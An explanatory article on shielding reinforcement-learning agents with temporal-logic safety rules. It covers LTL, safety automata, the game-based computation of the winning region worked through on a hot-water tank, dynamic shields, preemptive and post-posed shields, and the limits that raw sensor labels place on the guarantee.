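# Shielding reinforcement learning with temporal-logic safety rules, and why raw sensor inputs make it hard

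## Reinforcement learning, temporal logic and what a shield does

Shielding keeps a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error, within a safety rule that designers have written in a formal language. The shield is a separate program that restricts or replaces the agent's actions so that the rule holds both during and after training. Engineers compute the shield in advance from the rule and a finite model of the environment. The computation covers every course of events that the model allows, which gives a mathematical guarantee that the rule will hold. This guarantee requires the shield to have correct information about the current situation at every step. A simulator can supply this information directly from memory, but a robot with a camera has to infer it from pixels, which weakens the guarantee.

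### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step, the agent observes the environment's state and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward. The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, a function giving the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, treats this as a restriction on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future.

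A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes. The return is the sum of rewards over time, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. It does not know the probabilities at the start, so it has to explore, which means trying actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict.

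Some of those consequences will be bad. A large negative reward can discourage them, but the agent usually learns about the penalty by incurring it. And because the return is a sum of rewards, the best policy may still incur the penalty if other rewards outweigh it.

The textbook's can-collecting robot has a battery that is either high or low. It can search for cans or wait for people to bring them, and on a low battery it can also recharge. If the battery runs out, someone has to rescue the robot, and it receives a reward of −3. Suppose that a successful search yields 2 cans on average and a wait yields 1, that a search leaves the charge level unchanged with probability 0.95, and that the discount factor γ is 0.9. The policy with the highest expected return then keeps searching on a low battery, even though one in twenty of those searches drains it completely. Starting from a low battery,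 the expected return is about 18.1 for this policy and 17.5 for recharging first. A penalty of 6 instead of 3 would make recharging the better choice, but to work that out the designer needs the probabilities that the agent was supposed to learn.

Experiments show the same weaknesses. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) trained a simulated car to drive around a block, with a penalty and a restart after every crash. Without a shield, the car's reward rose over time, but it was still crashing when the simulation ended. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) placed an agent on slippery tiles beside lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for sliding into the lava. The unshielded agent's reward levelled off at a reasonable value, but it kept sliding into the lava throughout training. Heavier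 penalties can also hurt performance. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, an unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the top score that the other agents reached.

Penalties alone can sometimes teach an agent to act safely. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated delivery drone that eventually learned from penalties alone to avoid a hostile second drone. It had many collisions while learning, which is tolerable only in a simulator.

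### Writing the rule down

A shield starts from the rule itself. The usual language is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying computer programs. An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, an endless sequence of steps with a list, at each step, of the basic facts that hold there. "And" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬) combine facts within a step. Four further operators reach across steps:

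- X p, "next": p holds at the following step.
- G p, "always" (from "globally"): p holds at this step and every later one.
- F p, "eventually" (from "finally"): p holds at this step or some later one.
- p U q, "until": q holds at this step or some later one, and p holds at every step before that.

Alshiekh and colleagues explain the notation with the formula G(r ∨ X g). Let r mean "the car is at rest" and g mean "there is a gap ahead". On its own, r is true of a trace if the car is at rest at step 0, and X g is true if there is a gap at step 1. The formula r ∨ X g is true if at least one of these holds. Adding G applies the requirement at every step, so for each i, the car must be at rest at step i or there must be a gap at step i + 1.

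Suppose a trace begins with the car at rest at step 0, moving with no gap ahead at step 1, moving with a gap ahead at step 2, and at rest with no gap ahead at step 3. Step 0 passes because the car is at rest. Step 1 passes because there is a gap at step 2. Step 2 fails because the car is moving, which requires a gap at step 3, and there is none. The formula is therefore false of this trace, whatever happens from step 4 onwards.

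### Safety and liveness

A property is a safety property if every infinite trace that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair (Alpern and Schneider, 1985, *Defining Liveness*). This beginning is called a bad prefix. A safety property can be a plain invariant, such as "the tank never holds less than one litre", or it can involve timing, as in "a valve, once opened, stays open for at least three seconds".

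A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, as in F(destination reached). Under Alpern and Schneider's definition, every finite execution has at least one continuation that satisfies the property, so, unlike a safety property, it cannot be violated by a finite execution. For example, a drone that has wandered for a year may still reach its destination.

Many everyday requirements combine safety and liveness. The formula p U q has a safety part (p does not fail before q happens) and a liveness part (q does happen), and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Adding a deadline removes the liveness part. For example, the liveness property "the drone reaches its target" becomes a safety property when "within 30 minutes" is added, because any violation is known once 30 minutes have passed.

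This distinction matters in practice because a shield sees only the finite past and must intervene before a bad prefix is complete. A pure liveness property has no bad prefixes, so there is never a point at which the shield must intervene. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can partly address this by keeping the agent out of states where the good outcome has become impossible, such as a drained battery halfway to the destination. If the agent also explores enough to reach the goal eventually, the liveness property is satisfied. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses a fragment of LTL that covers both safety and liveness properties. Most shields, though, enforce only safety properties.

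### Labels

The formula G(r ∨ X g) depends on two facts, r and g. The state of a real or simulated car includes many more, most of them irrelevant to the rule. A label is the set of safety-relevant facts that hold in a state, and the labelling function maps each state to its label.

In Alshiekh and colleagues' driving experiment, the state consists of four numbers: the car's two coordinates on a 480-by-480-pixel map, and the sine and cosine of its heading. The rule is to avoid hitting a wall. The label records which side of the car, if any, has a wall less than 60 pixels away. A few lines of arithmetic can compute the label from the coordinates and heading.

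The label leaves out the exact distance to the wall, the heading, and whether the car is going around the block in the direction that earns reward. A car 55 pixels from a wall on its left and drifting away therefore gets the same label as a car 5 pixels from that wall and drifting into it. A shield can recover some of the missing information by tracking earlier labels and actions, but it has to allow for the worst case where it cannot.

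Leaving details out of the model also makes the method computationally feasible. In Könighofer and colleagues' drone example, the designer can shrink the model by dropping the temperature and the delivery address, since neither affects whether the drone hits a building. In Pranger and Könighofer's software, the user writes the labelling function as a short piece of Python that turns each observation into values for the model's variables. Sometimes the function only copies the agent's coordinates, but when the model is coarser, it also has to sort continuous readings into ranges.

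The mathematical guarantee is that the sequence of labels and actions never breaks the formula. The proof assumes, but does not check, that the labels are correct, for example that "wall on the left" appears exactly when there is a wall on the left.

### The shield's place and its inputs

The shield stands between the agent and the environment. Depending on the design, it either gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from or replaces any unsafe action the agent chooses with a safe one.

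A shield must meet two requirements. Correctness means that the safety rule holds whatever the agent tries to do. Minimum interference means that the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation that could not then be prevented. Without the second requirement, the problem would be trivial, because a shield could stop a car from hitting a wall by keeping it parked forever.

To meet both aims a shield needs three inputs:

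| Input | Content | When the shield needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | The safety rule, in temporal logic | Once, before training |
| Abstraction | A finite model of how labels can change after each action | Once, before training |
| Current label | The safety-relevant facts that hold now | At every step, in training and in use |

A shield needs more than the formula, because a violation often becomes unavoidable well before it happens. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. Nothing abnormal is detectable until the car reaches the edge, when braking is useless, so the shield has to slow the car down long before then. How long before depends on how the car moves, which the abstraction describes. An algorithm then treats the situation as a game against the environment and works out in advance which actions to block.

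The abstraction is also the input practitioners find hardest to supply. Georgescu and colleagues observe that classical shields rely on hand-crafted abstractions and fixed rules, and cannot adapt when the environment differs from the designer's assumptions. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning (2026)* states that shielding requires knowledge of the safety-relevant dynamics, which is seldom available in practice.

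### From traffic lights to learning agents

Shielding comes from hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues considered circuits too complex to verify in full. They proposed leaving the circuit unchanged and attaching a small component, the shield, that enforces a few critical properties while the circuit runs. The shield already had to meet two requirements, correctness and minimum interference.

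Their example is a controller for the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. It must never show green to both roads, it must show red to both when an emergency vehicle approaches, and it must not switch the green from one road to the other without an all-red phase in between. A simple truth table can enforce the first two rules, but the third needs memory because whether an output is allowed depends on the previous one. Earlier enforcement methods halted a program when it violated a rule, or delayed its actions until they were known to be harmless. A traffic light can't halt or delay its output, so the shield has to correct a wrong output within the same time step.

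Two years later Alshiekh and colleagues, including Bloem and Könighofer, extended the method to reinforcement learning, and their work was formally published in 2018. This extension required a model of the environment. A shield can directly overwrite the lights that a traffic-light controller sets, but it can't overwrite a car's distance from a wall. Actions change that distance only through the environment, so the shield has to use the abstraction to predict their effects. Könighofer and colleagues add that Fulton and Platzer independently arrived at a related scheme that uses a theorem prover instead of the game.

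Uptake of shielding has been slow. Early applications were mostly computer games, and robotics and autonomous driving came later. Pranger and Könighofer, who have an interest in the matter because they make a shielding tool, attribute the delay mainly to missing software and the work of building models.

### A policy from images, a shield from images

In the 2017 paper, Alshiekh and colleagues shielded an agent that played *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine collects divers and has to surface for oxygen. The agent was a deep neural network whose only input was the colour image on the screen. The shield's two rules were that the submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out and must not surface with plenty of oxygen and no divers on board. The agent never broke either rule and scored as well as it did without a shield.

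The agent in this example learned from pixels, but the shield applied its two rules using the submarine's depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers. The experimenters read all three values from the internal state of the Atari simulator, so the shield did not process any pixels.

Showing that a policy works from images is little evidence that its shield does, and vice versa. A policy that works from images doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the shield uses only labels and actions, and the proof makes no assumption about how the agent chose its action. If the shield works from images, however, the labelling function has to extract the facts from a picture, and it can get them wrong. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can ensure that the agent never reaches a state marked "collision", but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. In a simulator, the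 designer can avoid this problem by reading the facts from memory, as in *Seaquest*, but a robot using a camera outside the simulator has no such memory to read.

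## How a shield is computed from a temporal-logic formula

To compute a shield, Alshiekh and colleagues turn the formula into a small automaton and write the abstraction as a second one. They combine the two into a game between the system and its environment, then solve it backwards from the positions where the rule is broken. The solution lists the actions permitted in each situation. Their running example, a hot-water tank, is small enough to work through by hand.

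### The tank and its rule

The tank holds 100 litres. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second while the inlet valve is open, and does not flow in while it is closed. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre a second. Once a second, the agent sets the valve to open or closed, with the task of saving energy. The heater's energy use depends on the water level, but the designers do not know how, so the agent has to find the levels at which the heater uses little energy by trial.

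The safety rule requires that the tank never run dry or overflow, and that the valve keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. In LTL, the rule has four parts joined by "and". The arrow means "if … then", and XX means "two steps later".

- G(level > 0): the tank never runs dry.
- G(level < 100): the tank never overflows.
- G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)): a valve that has just closed stays closed for two more steps.
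- G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)): a valve that has just opened stays open for two more steps.

### From formula to safety automaton

A shield tracks the rule with a safety automaton. The automaton consists of a finite set of states Q, a start state q₀, a set F ⊆ Q of safe states, and a transition function δ that maps each state and label-action pair to the next state. A trace satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton, reading the trace pair by pair, never leaves F.

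Standard algorithms can check whether an LTL formula expresses a safety property and, if it does, translate it into an automaton. In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the formula's length, but short rules usually give small automata. Each state encodes the information about the past needed to enforce the rule. For the traffic lights of Bloem and colleagues, three safe states are enough: the highway has green, the farm road has green, or both have red.

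For the tank, the automaton has to remember the valve's setting and how long it has lasted, up to three seconds. After that the valve is free to change, and a longer wait makes no difference. This gives six safe states, and an error state that the automaton can never leave:

| State | Valve history | Next state after "open" | Next state after "close" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Closed for 3 seconds or more | b | a |
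| b | Open for 1 second | c | error |
| c | Open for 2 seconds | d | error |
| d | Open for 3 seconds or more | d | e |
| e | Closed for 1 second | error | f |
| f | Closed for 2 seconds | error | a |

The automaton doesn't need to remember past water levels, because the current label is enough to determine whether the level is acceptable. It distinguishes only three cases: below 1 litre, from 1 to 99 litres, and above 99 litres. A level below 1 litre or above 99 litres leads to the error state whatever the valve does. This is stricter than the formula by one litre at each end, since a tank holding half a litre is not yet dry. The stricter version is safe to use because any trace that satisfies it also satisfies the original formula.

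On its own, this automaton can detect an overflow only when it happens, because it contains no information about how fast the tank fills.

### The abstraction as a second automaton

Alshiekh and colleagues write the abstraction as an automaton too. It reads the same pairs of labels and actions, but here the error state marks behaviour that the real environment cannot produce. Formally, an automaton is an abstraction of an MDP if every trace that the MDP can produce keeps the automaton in its safe states. The abstraction may therefore also allow traces that the MDP cannot produce.

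The tank's abstraction has 100 safe states, one for each one-litre band of water, and the current state records the last band the level was in. Band k runs from k to k + 1 litres. With the valve open, the net flow is at least 1 − 1 = 0 litres a second and at most 2 − 0 = 2, so from band k the level can stay there or rise to band k + 1 or k + 2. With the valve closed, the net flow is between −1 and 0, so the level stays in band k or falls to band k − 1. Any other change of band leads to the error state.

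The abstraction leaves out the heater's energy use and all probabilities. It is finite, although the real level is continuous. Its designer needs to know only the limits on the flows, not how the outflow varies within them.

### Combining the two into a game

The two automata run side by side on the same trace, and their product forms a safety game. Writing Q_M, F_M and δ_M for the abstraction's states, safe states and transition function, the game has these components:

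- Positions: G = Q × Q_M, the pairs (q, m) of a rule state and an abstraction state.
- Starting position: the pair of the two start states.
- Moves of the environment: the labels L.
- Moves of the system: the actions A.
- Transition function: δ_G((q, m), l, a) = (δ(q, (l, a)), δ_M(m, (l, a))).
- Safe positions: F_G, the pairs (q, m) in which q is in F or m is not in F_M.

In each turn the environment picks a label, the system picks an action, and the transition function gives the next position. The system wins a play if every position in it is safe.

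Under the second condition for a safe position, "m is not in F_M", the system wins any play in which the environment does something the abstraction excludes. Without this condition, the environment could win the tank game by raising the level from 50 litres to 100 in a single second, and no valve setting would be safe. The condition also means that the guarantee does not cover a real environment that breaks the abstraction.

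For the tank, six rule states and 100 bands combine to make 600 positions. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all positions where the rule is broken into one error position, and all positions where the abstraction is broken into one "paradise" position, from which the system always wins. These two bring the total to 602.

Treating the environment as an opponent covers every case. In the drone example of Könighofer and colleagues, the MDP assigns a probability to the wind pushing a northward move to the north-east. The game drops this probability and lets the opponent choose the wind's effect each time. A shield that wins against the worst wind also wins against any real wind, but the game treats rare gusts the same as frequent ones.

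### Finding the winning region

The winning region W is the set of positions from which the system can keep the play safe for ever, whatever the environment does. The algorithm finds it by elimination. It starts with all safe positions and removes those where some label leaves the system without a good reply. Each removal can make further positions hopeless, so the algorithm repeats the pass until nothing changes:

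```
W := F_G
repeat
    Old := W
    for each position g in Old
        if there is a label l such that
           no action a has δ_G(g, l, a) in Old
            remove g from W
until W = Old
return W
```

The loop must stop, because every pass except the last removes at least one of finitely many positions. When it stops, every remaining position has, for each possible label, at least one action that leads to a remaining position, so the system can stay inside W forever. If pass n removes a position, the environment can force a violation from there within n turns, so the algorithm never removes a position from which the system could have stayed safe.

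Written this way, the algorithm may check the whole game on every pass. A faster version counts, for each position and label, the actions that still lead into W. When a position drops out of W, the program lowers the counters only for transitions that lead to that position. A position drops out when any of its counters reaches zero. The program handles each transition once, so its running time is linear in the size of the game graph, as Könighofer and colleagues report. The tank game has 602 positions, 100 labels and 2 actions, which make about 120,000 transitions. On a desktop computer, Alshiekh and colleagues computed the tank's shield in under a second, and those for the simulated car and a 9-by-9 grid world in 2 seconds each.

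Solving the game takes time linear in its size, but that size can grow quickly. The number of positions is the product of the two automata's sizes, and each independent yes-or-no fact added to the abstraction can double that number. Könighofer and colleagues put the current limit at environments with billions of states and expect real applications to need far more.

### The tank, solved by hand

For the tank, it is easier to let the valve act first and the water level change afterwards, as Alshiekh and colleagues do in their drawing of the game. The removal test then changes slightly, and a position drops out if every action has at least one possible outcome outside W.

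Positions in bands 0 and 99 are lost from the outset, because the level there is already below 1 litre or at the upper limit. The first pass removes positions in which the valve closed one or two seconds ago and the level is in band 1. Opening the valve would break the three-second rule, and keeping it closed may let the level fall into band 0. The first pass also removes positions in which the valve opened one or two seconds ago and the level is in band 97 or 98, because the valve has to stay open and the level may rise by two bands.

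The remaining passes go as follows:

| Pass | Lost because the tank may run dry | Lost because the tank may overflow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Closed for 1 or 2 seconds, band 1 | Open for 1 or 2 seconds, bands 97 and 98 |
| 2 | Closed for 1 second, band 2 | Open for 1 second, bands 95 and 96 |
| 3 | None | None |

The second pass removes the position where the level is in band 2 and the valve has been closed for one second. The valve must stay closed, so the level may fall to band 1, and the first pass already showed that the resulting position is lost. The third pass removes nothing, so the algorithm stops. Outside bands 0 and 99, only nine positions are lost.

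The shield follows directly from W. In position g with label l, it permits the actions

λ(g, l) = {a ∈ A : δ_G(g, l, a) ∈ W},

that is, those whose successor lies in the winning region. Take a valve that has been open for at least three seconds while the level is in band 3. The rule allows it to close, but closing may lead to band 2 with a valve that has been closed for one second, which is a lost position. The shield therefore blocks "close" and leaves "open". After the agent has acted, the shield applies δ_G to find its new position and is ready for the next label.

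The same limits follow from arithmetic. Opening the valve commits the system to three seconds of inflow at up to 2 litres a second, possibly with no outflow, so the level may rise by 3 × 2 = 6 litres. To stay at or below 99 litres, it must start no higher than 99 − 6 = 93. Closing the valve commits the system to three seconds with no inflow and up to 1 litre a second of outflow, so the level may fall by 3 litres. To stay at or above 1 litre, it must start no lower than 1 + 3 = 4. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve above 93 litres and closing it below 4, which are the thresholds Alshiekh and colleagues report.

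The level must also stay safe after the three seconds. At 99 litres the valve can close again, which stops the level from rising. At 1 litre it can open, and the level stops falling because the inflow of at least 1 litre a second covers any outflow. If the inflow could drop to half a litre a second, the level could keep falling even with the valve open. The backward passes would then remove band 1 in every valve state, then band 2, and so on up the tank until the winning region was empty. An empty winning region means no shield exists for this rule and abstraction, so the designer has to weaken the rule or find better information about the environment.

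### Why a check one step ahead is not enough

A simpler safety filter would check only the next second and block any action that could break the rule in that time. Suppose the tank holds 96 litres and the valve has been closed for a while. Opening the valve brings the level to at most 98 litres, so the filter permits it. If the level reaches 98, the filter is in a stuck state, in which it can permit no action, because keeping the valve open for another second could bring the tank to 100 litres and closing it after only one second would break the wear rule.

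Looking two seconds ahead can still fail. At 94 litres, two seconds of inflow bring the tank to at most 98 litres, which is acceptable, but the compulsory third second may bring it to 100. Three seconds would be enough for this tank, but the required distance depends on the environment. The backward iteration finds that distance, so the designer doesn't have to choose it. In the drone example of Könighofer and colleagues, a drone beside a building is already lost, since a move east hits the wall and the wind may turn a move north into a collision. Further passes extend the lost zone to cells from which the wind can force a collision in two or three moves.

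Experiments do not always show the difference. Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian (2024), in *Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking*, compared several shields on a simulated Earth-imaging satellite. The satellite had to keep its battery above 20% and its reaction wheels, which spin to turn it, below 80% of their top speed. The strict game left no safe action in their model, so they allowed a small risk at each step. One shield checked only the next step. Another also removed states with no permitted action and repeated this until nothing changed, as in the loop above.

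Reed and colleagues tested each shield in 1,000 simulated runs. An agent trained with the safety rule in its reward, but without a shield, broke the rule in 11.7% of runs when it flew without one, in 0.6% with the one-step shield, and in 0.9% with the repeated check. The two shields differ by only three runs in a thousand, too few to favour either. Reed and colleagues suspect that their model's transition probabilities were so conservative that all the shields made similar choices. They also note that the one-step shield offers no long-term guarantee, because it can permit an action that leads to a state with no safe action.

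### Why the rule always holds

The proof of correctness has four premises:

1. At every step, the shield receives the true label of the current state.
2. The abstraction allows every trace that the real environment can produce.
3. The starting position lies in the winning region W.
4. The environment executes only actions that the shield permits.

The shield starts in W by the third premise. It permits only actions whose successor is in W, so by the fourth premise its position stays in W after every step. Every position in W has, by construction, at least one such action for every label, so the list of permitted actions is never empty.

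Every position in W is a safe position of the game, which means that either the rule automaton is in a safe state or the abstraction automaton has reached its error state. The first two premises rule out the error state, because the abstraction automaton reads true labels from an environment that the abstraction covers. The rule automaton therefore stays in its safe states forever, so the trace satisfies the formula by definition.

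The conclusion holds on every run and needs no premise about how likely each label is. The uncertainty is in the premises about the environment, mostly the first two. If the label is wrong even once, the shield may compute the wrong position and base all its later lists of actions on that error.

### What "minimum interference" means

The second proof shows that the shield blocks an action only when necessary. If the shield blocks an action, the action's successor lies outside W, so the environment can force a violation from there however the system plays. It can do so using only labels that the abstraction allows, since any other label would take the play to the paradise position. Because the rule is a safety property, the violation occurs after finitely many steps.

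This shows only that the abstraction allows a violation, and the real environment might never produce it. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore construct a second MDP, which draws each label uniformly at random from those the abstraction allows. This MDP fits the abstraction and could have produced everything the shield has observed so far. Every finite sequence of allowed labels has a positive probability, including the one that leads to the violation. If the shield permitted the action, the second MDP would therefore break the rule with positive probability, whatever the agent and the shield did afterwards. The shield's inputs could have come from either the real environment or this MDP, so it has to block the action.

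Suppose the tank's valve closes while the level is in band 3. In the second MDP, the level either stays in its band or drops by one, each with probability ½. Three drops in a row would take the level to band 0. The chance of this is ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8, and the valve cannot reopen in time to prevent it.

"Minimum" therefore means minimum among shields that must be correct for every environment the abstraction allows. A shield may still block actions that are safe in the actual environment. Suppose the pipes in one building never let out more than half a litre a second, but the designer knows only the general limit of 1 litre a second. The shield would block closing the valve at 3 litres, even though at least 1.5 litres would remain after three seconds.

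The coarseness of the labels matters just as much. If the abstraction used bands of 5 litres instead of 1, the game would shrink from 602 positions to 6 × 20 + 2 = 122. But the abstraction would no longer record where the level lies within its band, so it would have to allow for a fall of a whole band every second, although the real level falls by at most 1 litre. The lowest band, from 0 to 5 litres, would count as unsafe because it includes an almost empty tank. In the abstraction, the level could then fall three bands during three seconds with the valve closed, so the shield would block closing the valve below 20 litres instead of below 4. By the same reasoning, it would block opening the valve from 80 litres upwards instead of from 93. The proof of minimum interference holds for each shield relative to its own abstraction.

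The hardware shields of Bloem and colleagues used a different measure. The shield could deviate from the circuit's output for at most k consecutive steps after a violation became unavoidable for some future inputs. If a second violation came during this recovery, the shield stopped limiting its deviations and enforced only correctness. After the shield corrected an output, the circuit's intended behavior was unclear, and so was the automaton state from which to continue. Their shield therefore tracked all the possibilities. The version for reinforcement learning avoids this difficulty because its next state depends on the action that the environment executes.

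### Rules that change while the system runs

This computation assumes that the rule is fixed in advance. A robot in an unfamiliar building must avoid obstacles, but it learns where they are only when its sensors detect them. Each new obstacle changes the set of forbidden places, so the shield needs a new winning region, and computing one from scratch takes time while the robot is moving. Computing shields for every possible arrangement beforehand is infeasible, since even a 20-by-20 grid of cells, each free or blocked, has 2⁴⁰⁰ arrangements.

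Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, do part of the computation before the robot starts and the rest while it runs. They start with a finite list of basic rules, each of the form "always stay within this set of states". For the robot, there is one rule for each grid cell that an obstacle could occupy. They solve one safety game per rule in advance and store all the permitted actions. At run time, the program looks up the stored solutions for the rules that currently apply and keeps only the actions that all of them permit.

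This intersection is not yet a shield, because two rules may each allow some action while no action satisfies both. For example, a tank with the same valve and flows but only 7 litres of capacity must stay between 1 and 6 litres. If it holds 1.5 litres and the valve has been closed for several seconds, the rule against running dry requires the valve to open now, but the rule against overflowing forbids it because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. Keeping the valve always open would satisfy the first rule, and keeping it always closed would satisfy the second, but the intersection is empty here.

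Corsi and colleagues therefore run the backward iteration once more on the intersection, removing states without a permitted action until none remain. For the 7-litre tank, this would correctly remove every state, because no shield exists for it. The second run takes less computation than starting from scratch because the stored solutions already exclude every action that breaks an individual rule, which leaves fewer transitions to check and usually fewer passes.

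The result is also just as permissive as a shield computed from scratch. For a safety rule on a given model, there is a single most permissive solution that never gets stuck, and it contains every other such solution. Any solution for two rules together also solves each rule separately, so it lies within the intersection of the two stored solutions, and intersecting them loses nothing that the combined rule would permit. Liveness rules generally have no such largest solution. For example, an agent may delay reaching its destination by any finite number of steps, but not forever, so there is no largest set of permitted delays.

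Switching from one shield to the next can be unsafe, because an action that was safe under the old rule might lead to a state that the new shield cannot handle. Corsi and colleagues treat everything beyond the robot's field of view as an obstacle, so each shield keeps the robot within the area it can currently see. If the new shield has no safe action for the robot's current state, the robot keeps using the old shield until a later one has a safe action. They prove that this procedure is safe and always leaves the robot a permitted action, provided that the obstacles do not move.

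They tested the method on a simulated car-like robot with small random disturbances, using three abstractions of increasing fineness. The preparation took these times on a personal computer:

| Grid size (x, y, heading) | Building the abstraction | Solving the games for all basic rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.30 | 2 min 12 s | 1 min |
| 0.08, 0.08, 0.25 | 4 min 40 s | 2 min 35 s |
| 0.06, 0.06, 0.20 | 9 min 35 s | 9 min 25 s |

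Corsi and colleagues compared the method's run-time updates with full recomputation on 70 random navigation problems for each abstraction. Updating the shield took on average between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step. Full recomputation almost always took longer, up to five times as long on the finest grid. But the modelled robot's control step was 0.1 seconds, so an update that takes seconds would be too slow to run at every step on a real robot with the same control step. The simulated robot also sometimes stopped making progress towards its goal, which does not violate any safety rule.

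## How the shield acts on a learning agent

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-posed shield lets the agent choose first and replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues introduced both for learning agents and computed them from the same winning region. Later papers often call them pre-shields and post-shields.

### One time step with each shield

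Suppose the hot-water tank holds 95.5 litres and its valve has been closed for several seconds. Opening the valve would commit the tank to three seconds of inflow and could overflow it, so "close" is the only safe action. With a preemptive shield, the next step goes as follows:

1. The shield receives the label, band 95, and looks up which actions stay in the winning region. It sends the agent a list containing only "close".
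2. The agent picks an action from the list.
3. The environment executes "close" and returns the new water level and a reward, which is higher when the heater uses less energy.
4. The agent updates its estimate of how good "close" is in this situation. The shield uses the executed action to compute its own next state.

With a post-posed shield, the agent chooses freely:

1. The agent picks "open".
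2. The shield receives the label and the action, finds that "open" leaves the winning region, and passes "close" to the environment instead.
3. The environment executes "close" and returns the new level and a reward.
4. The shield computes its next state from "close", the action that was really executed. The agent learns which action that was and updates its estimate for "close". It also has to record something for "open".

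At 50 litres, with the valve closed for just as long, both actions would be safe and neither shield would change anything.

In deep reinforcement learning, the preemptive list usually takes the form of a mask with one yes-or-no entry per action. If a policy network gives north, east and south the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the mask excludes north, the program sets north to zero and rescales the others to 0.6 and 0.4. Q-learning works with values instead of probabilities. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards, and with a mask it picks the permitted action with the highest estimate. After each step it applies the update

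Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where α is the learning rate, r the reward and s′ the next state. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the maximum should also run only over the actions a′ that the mask permits in s′. Otherwise the agent would value a state for actions it can never take there.

Masking is also sound for policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust a network's weights in the direction estimated to raise the expected return. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved that this estimate remains correct on average under masking. They studied moves that a game's rules forbid, but the calculation is the same for moves that a shield forbids. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) describes how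 an agent trained without a mask, as it learns to avoid an action where it is invalid, can also become less likely to choose it in unvisited states where it is valid, because the network shares features across states.

A preemptive shield leaves the final choice to the agent, but it has to check every action and needs a learning algorithm that accepts an action mask. A post-posed shield works with any learning algorithm, and even with a policy that no longer learns. It needs to find only one safe action, which matters when there are many actions or a continuous range of them.

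### Choosing the replacement

In the 2017 construction, the post-posed shield replaces an unsafe action with an arbitrary safe one that is fixed for each situation. Pranger and Könighofer's software lets the user choose whether the replacement is a fixed action such as braking, the lowest-risk action, or the safe action with the highest Q-value.

A poor choice of replacement action can keep the agent safe but stop it from finishing its task. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in a small grid world and then put obstacles across its learned route. A shield that replaced every unsafe move with "stop" left the agent standing permanently in front of the obstacles. Jin and colleagues' own shield uses a model of the environment to simulate the next few moves, with safety corrections included, and updates a temporary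 copy of the Q-values before the agent chooses. With a prediction horizon of one, the agent reached the goal in about 6% more steps than the shortest route. With a horizon of zero, it got caught in a loop. In their other test, a gate on the shortest route opened after a short wait, so stopping was the best response.

Alshiekh and colleagues instead let the agent submit a ranking of actions. The shield executes the highest-ranked safe action, and chooses one outside the ranking only if every ranked action is unsafe. For example, if a robot ranks north, east and south in that order, with a wall to the north and another robot about to enter the cell to the east, the shield sends it south. Jin and colleagues object that the designer has to fix the length of the ranking in advance. This is a small problem with Q-learning, because the Q-values already rank all the actions. The implementation in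 *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses the permitted action with the highest Q-value.

### What to record for the rejected action

When the shield replaces an action, the agent learns the reward for the replacement but not for the action it proposed. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent either penalize the rejected action or assign it the replacement's reward. If the agent proposes a ranked list of actions, it can do this for every rejected action, so a single step may produce several updates.

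In both cases, the shield has to stay on after training. With a penalty, the agent can learn that opening the valve at 95 litres is bad without ever overflowing the tank. But this is a learned estimate, so the final policy may still take unsafe actions, especially in situations that were rare in training. If the agent instead receives the reward for the shield's replacement action, "open" looks as good as "close" at 95 litres, because both choices have the same result under the shield. The best policy under the shield may therefore choose "open", which could cause an overflow once the shield is removed. Preemptive shields have a similar problem, because the agent never experiences the consequences of the actions they block.

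Researchers disagree about which option leads to better learning. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a post-posed shield can break the link between an action and its reward, and recommend tying the reward to the action the shield executed. Krasowski and colleagues tested this on a simulated quadrotor that had to hold its position, using five learning algorithm variants with ten random seeds each. Penalizing the proposed action gave the highest reward and the fewest corrections. Recording the executed action helped only when the shield chose the safe action closest to the proposed one, and it made learning worse when the shield chose a safe action at random.

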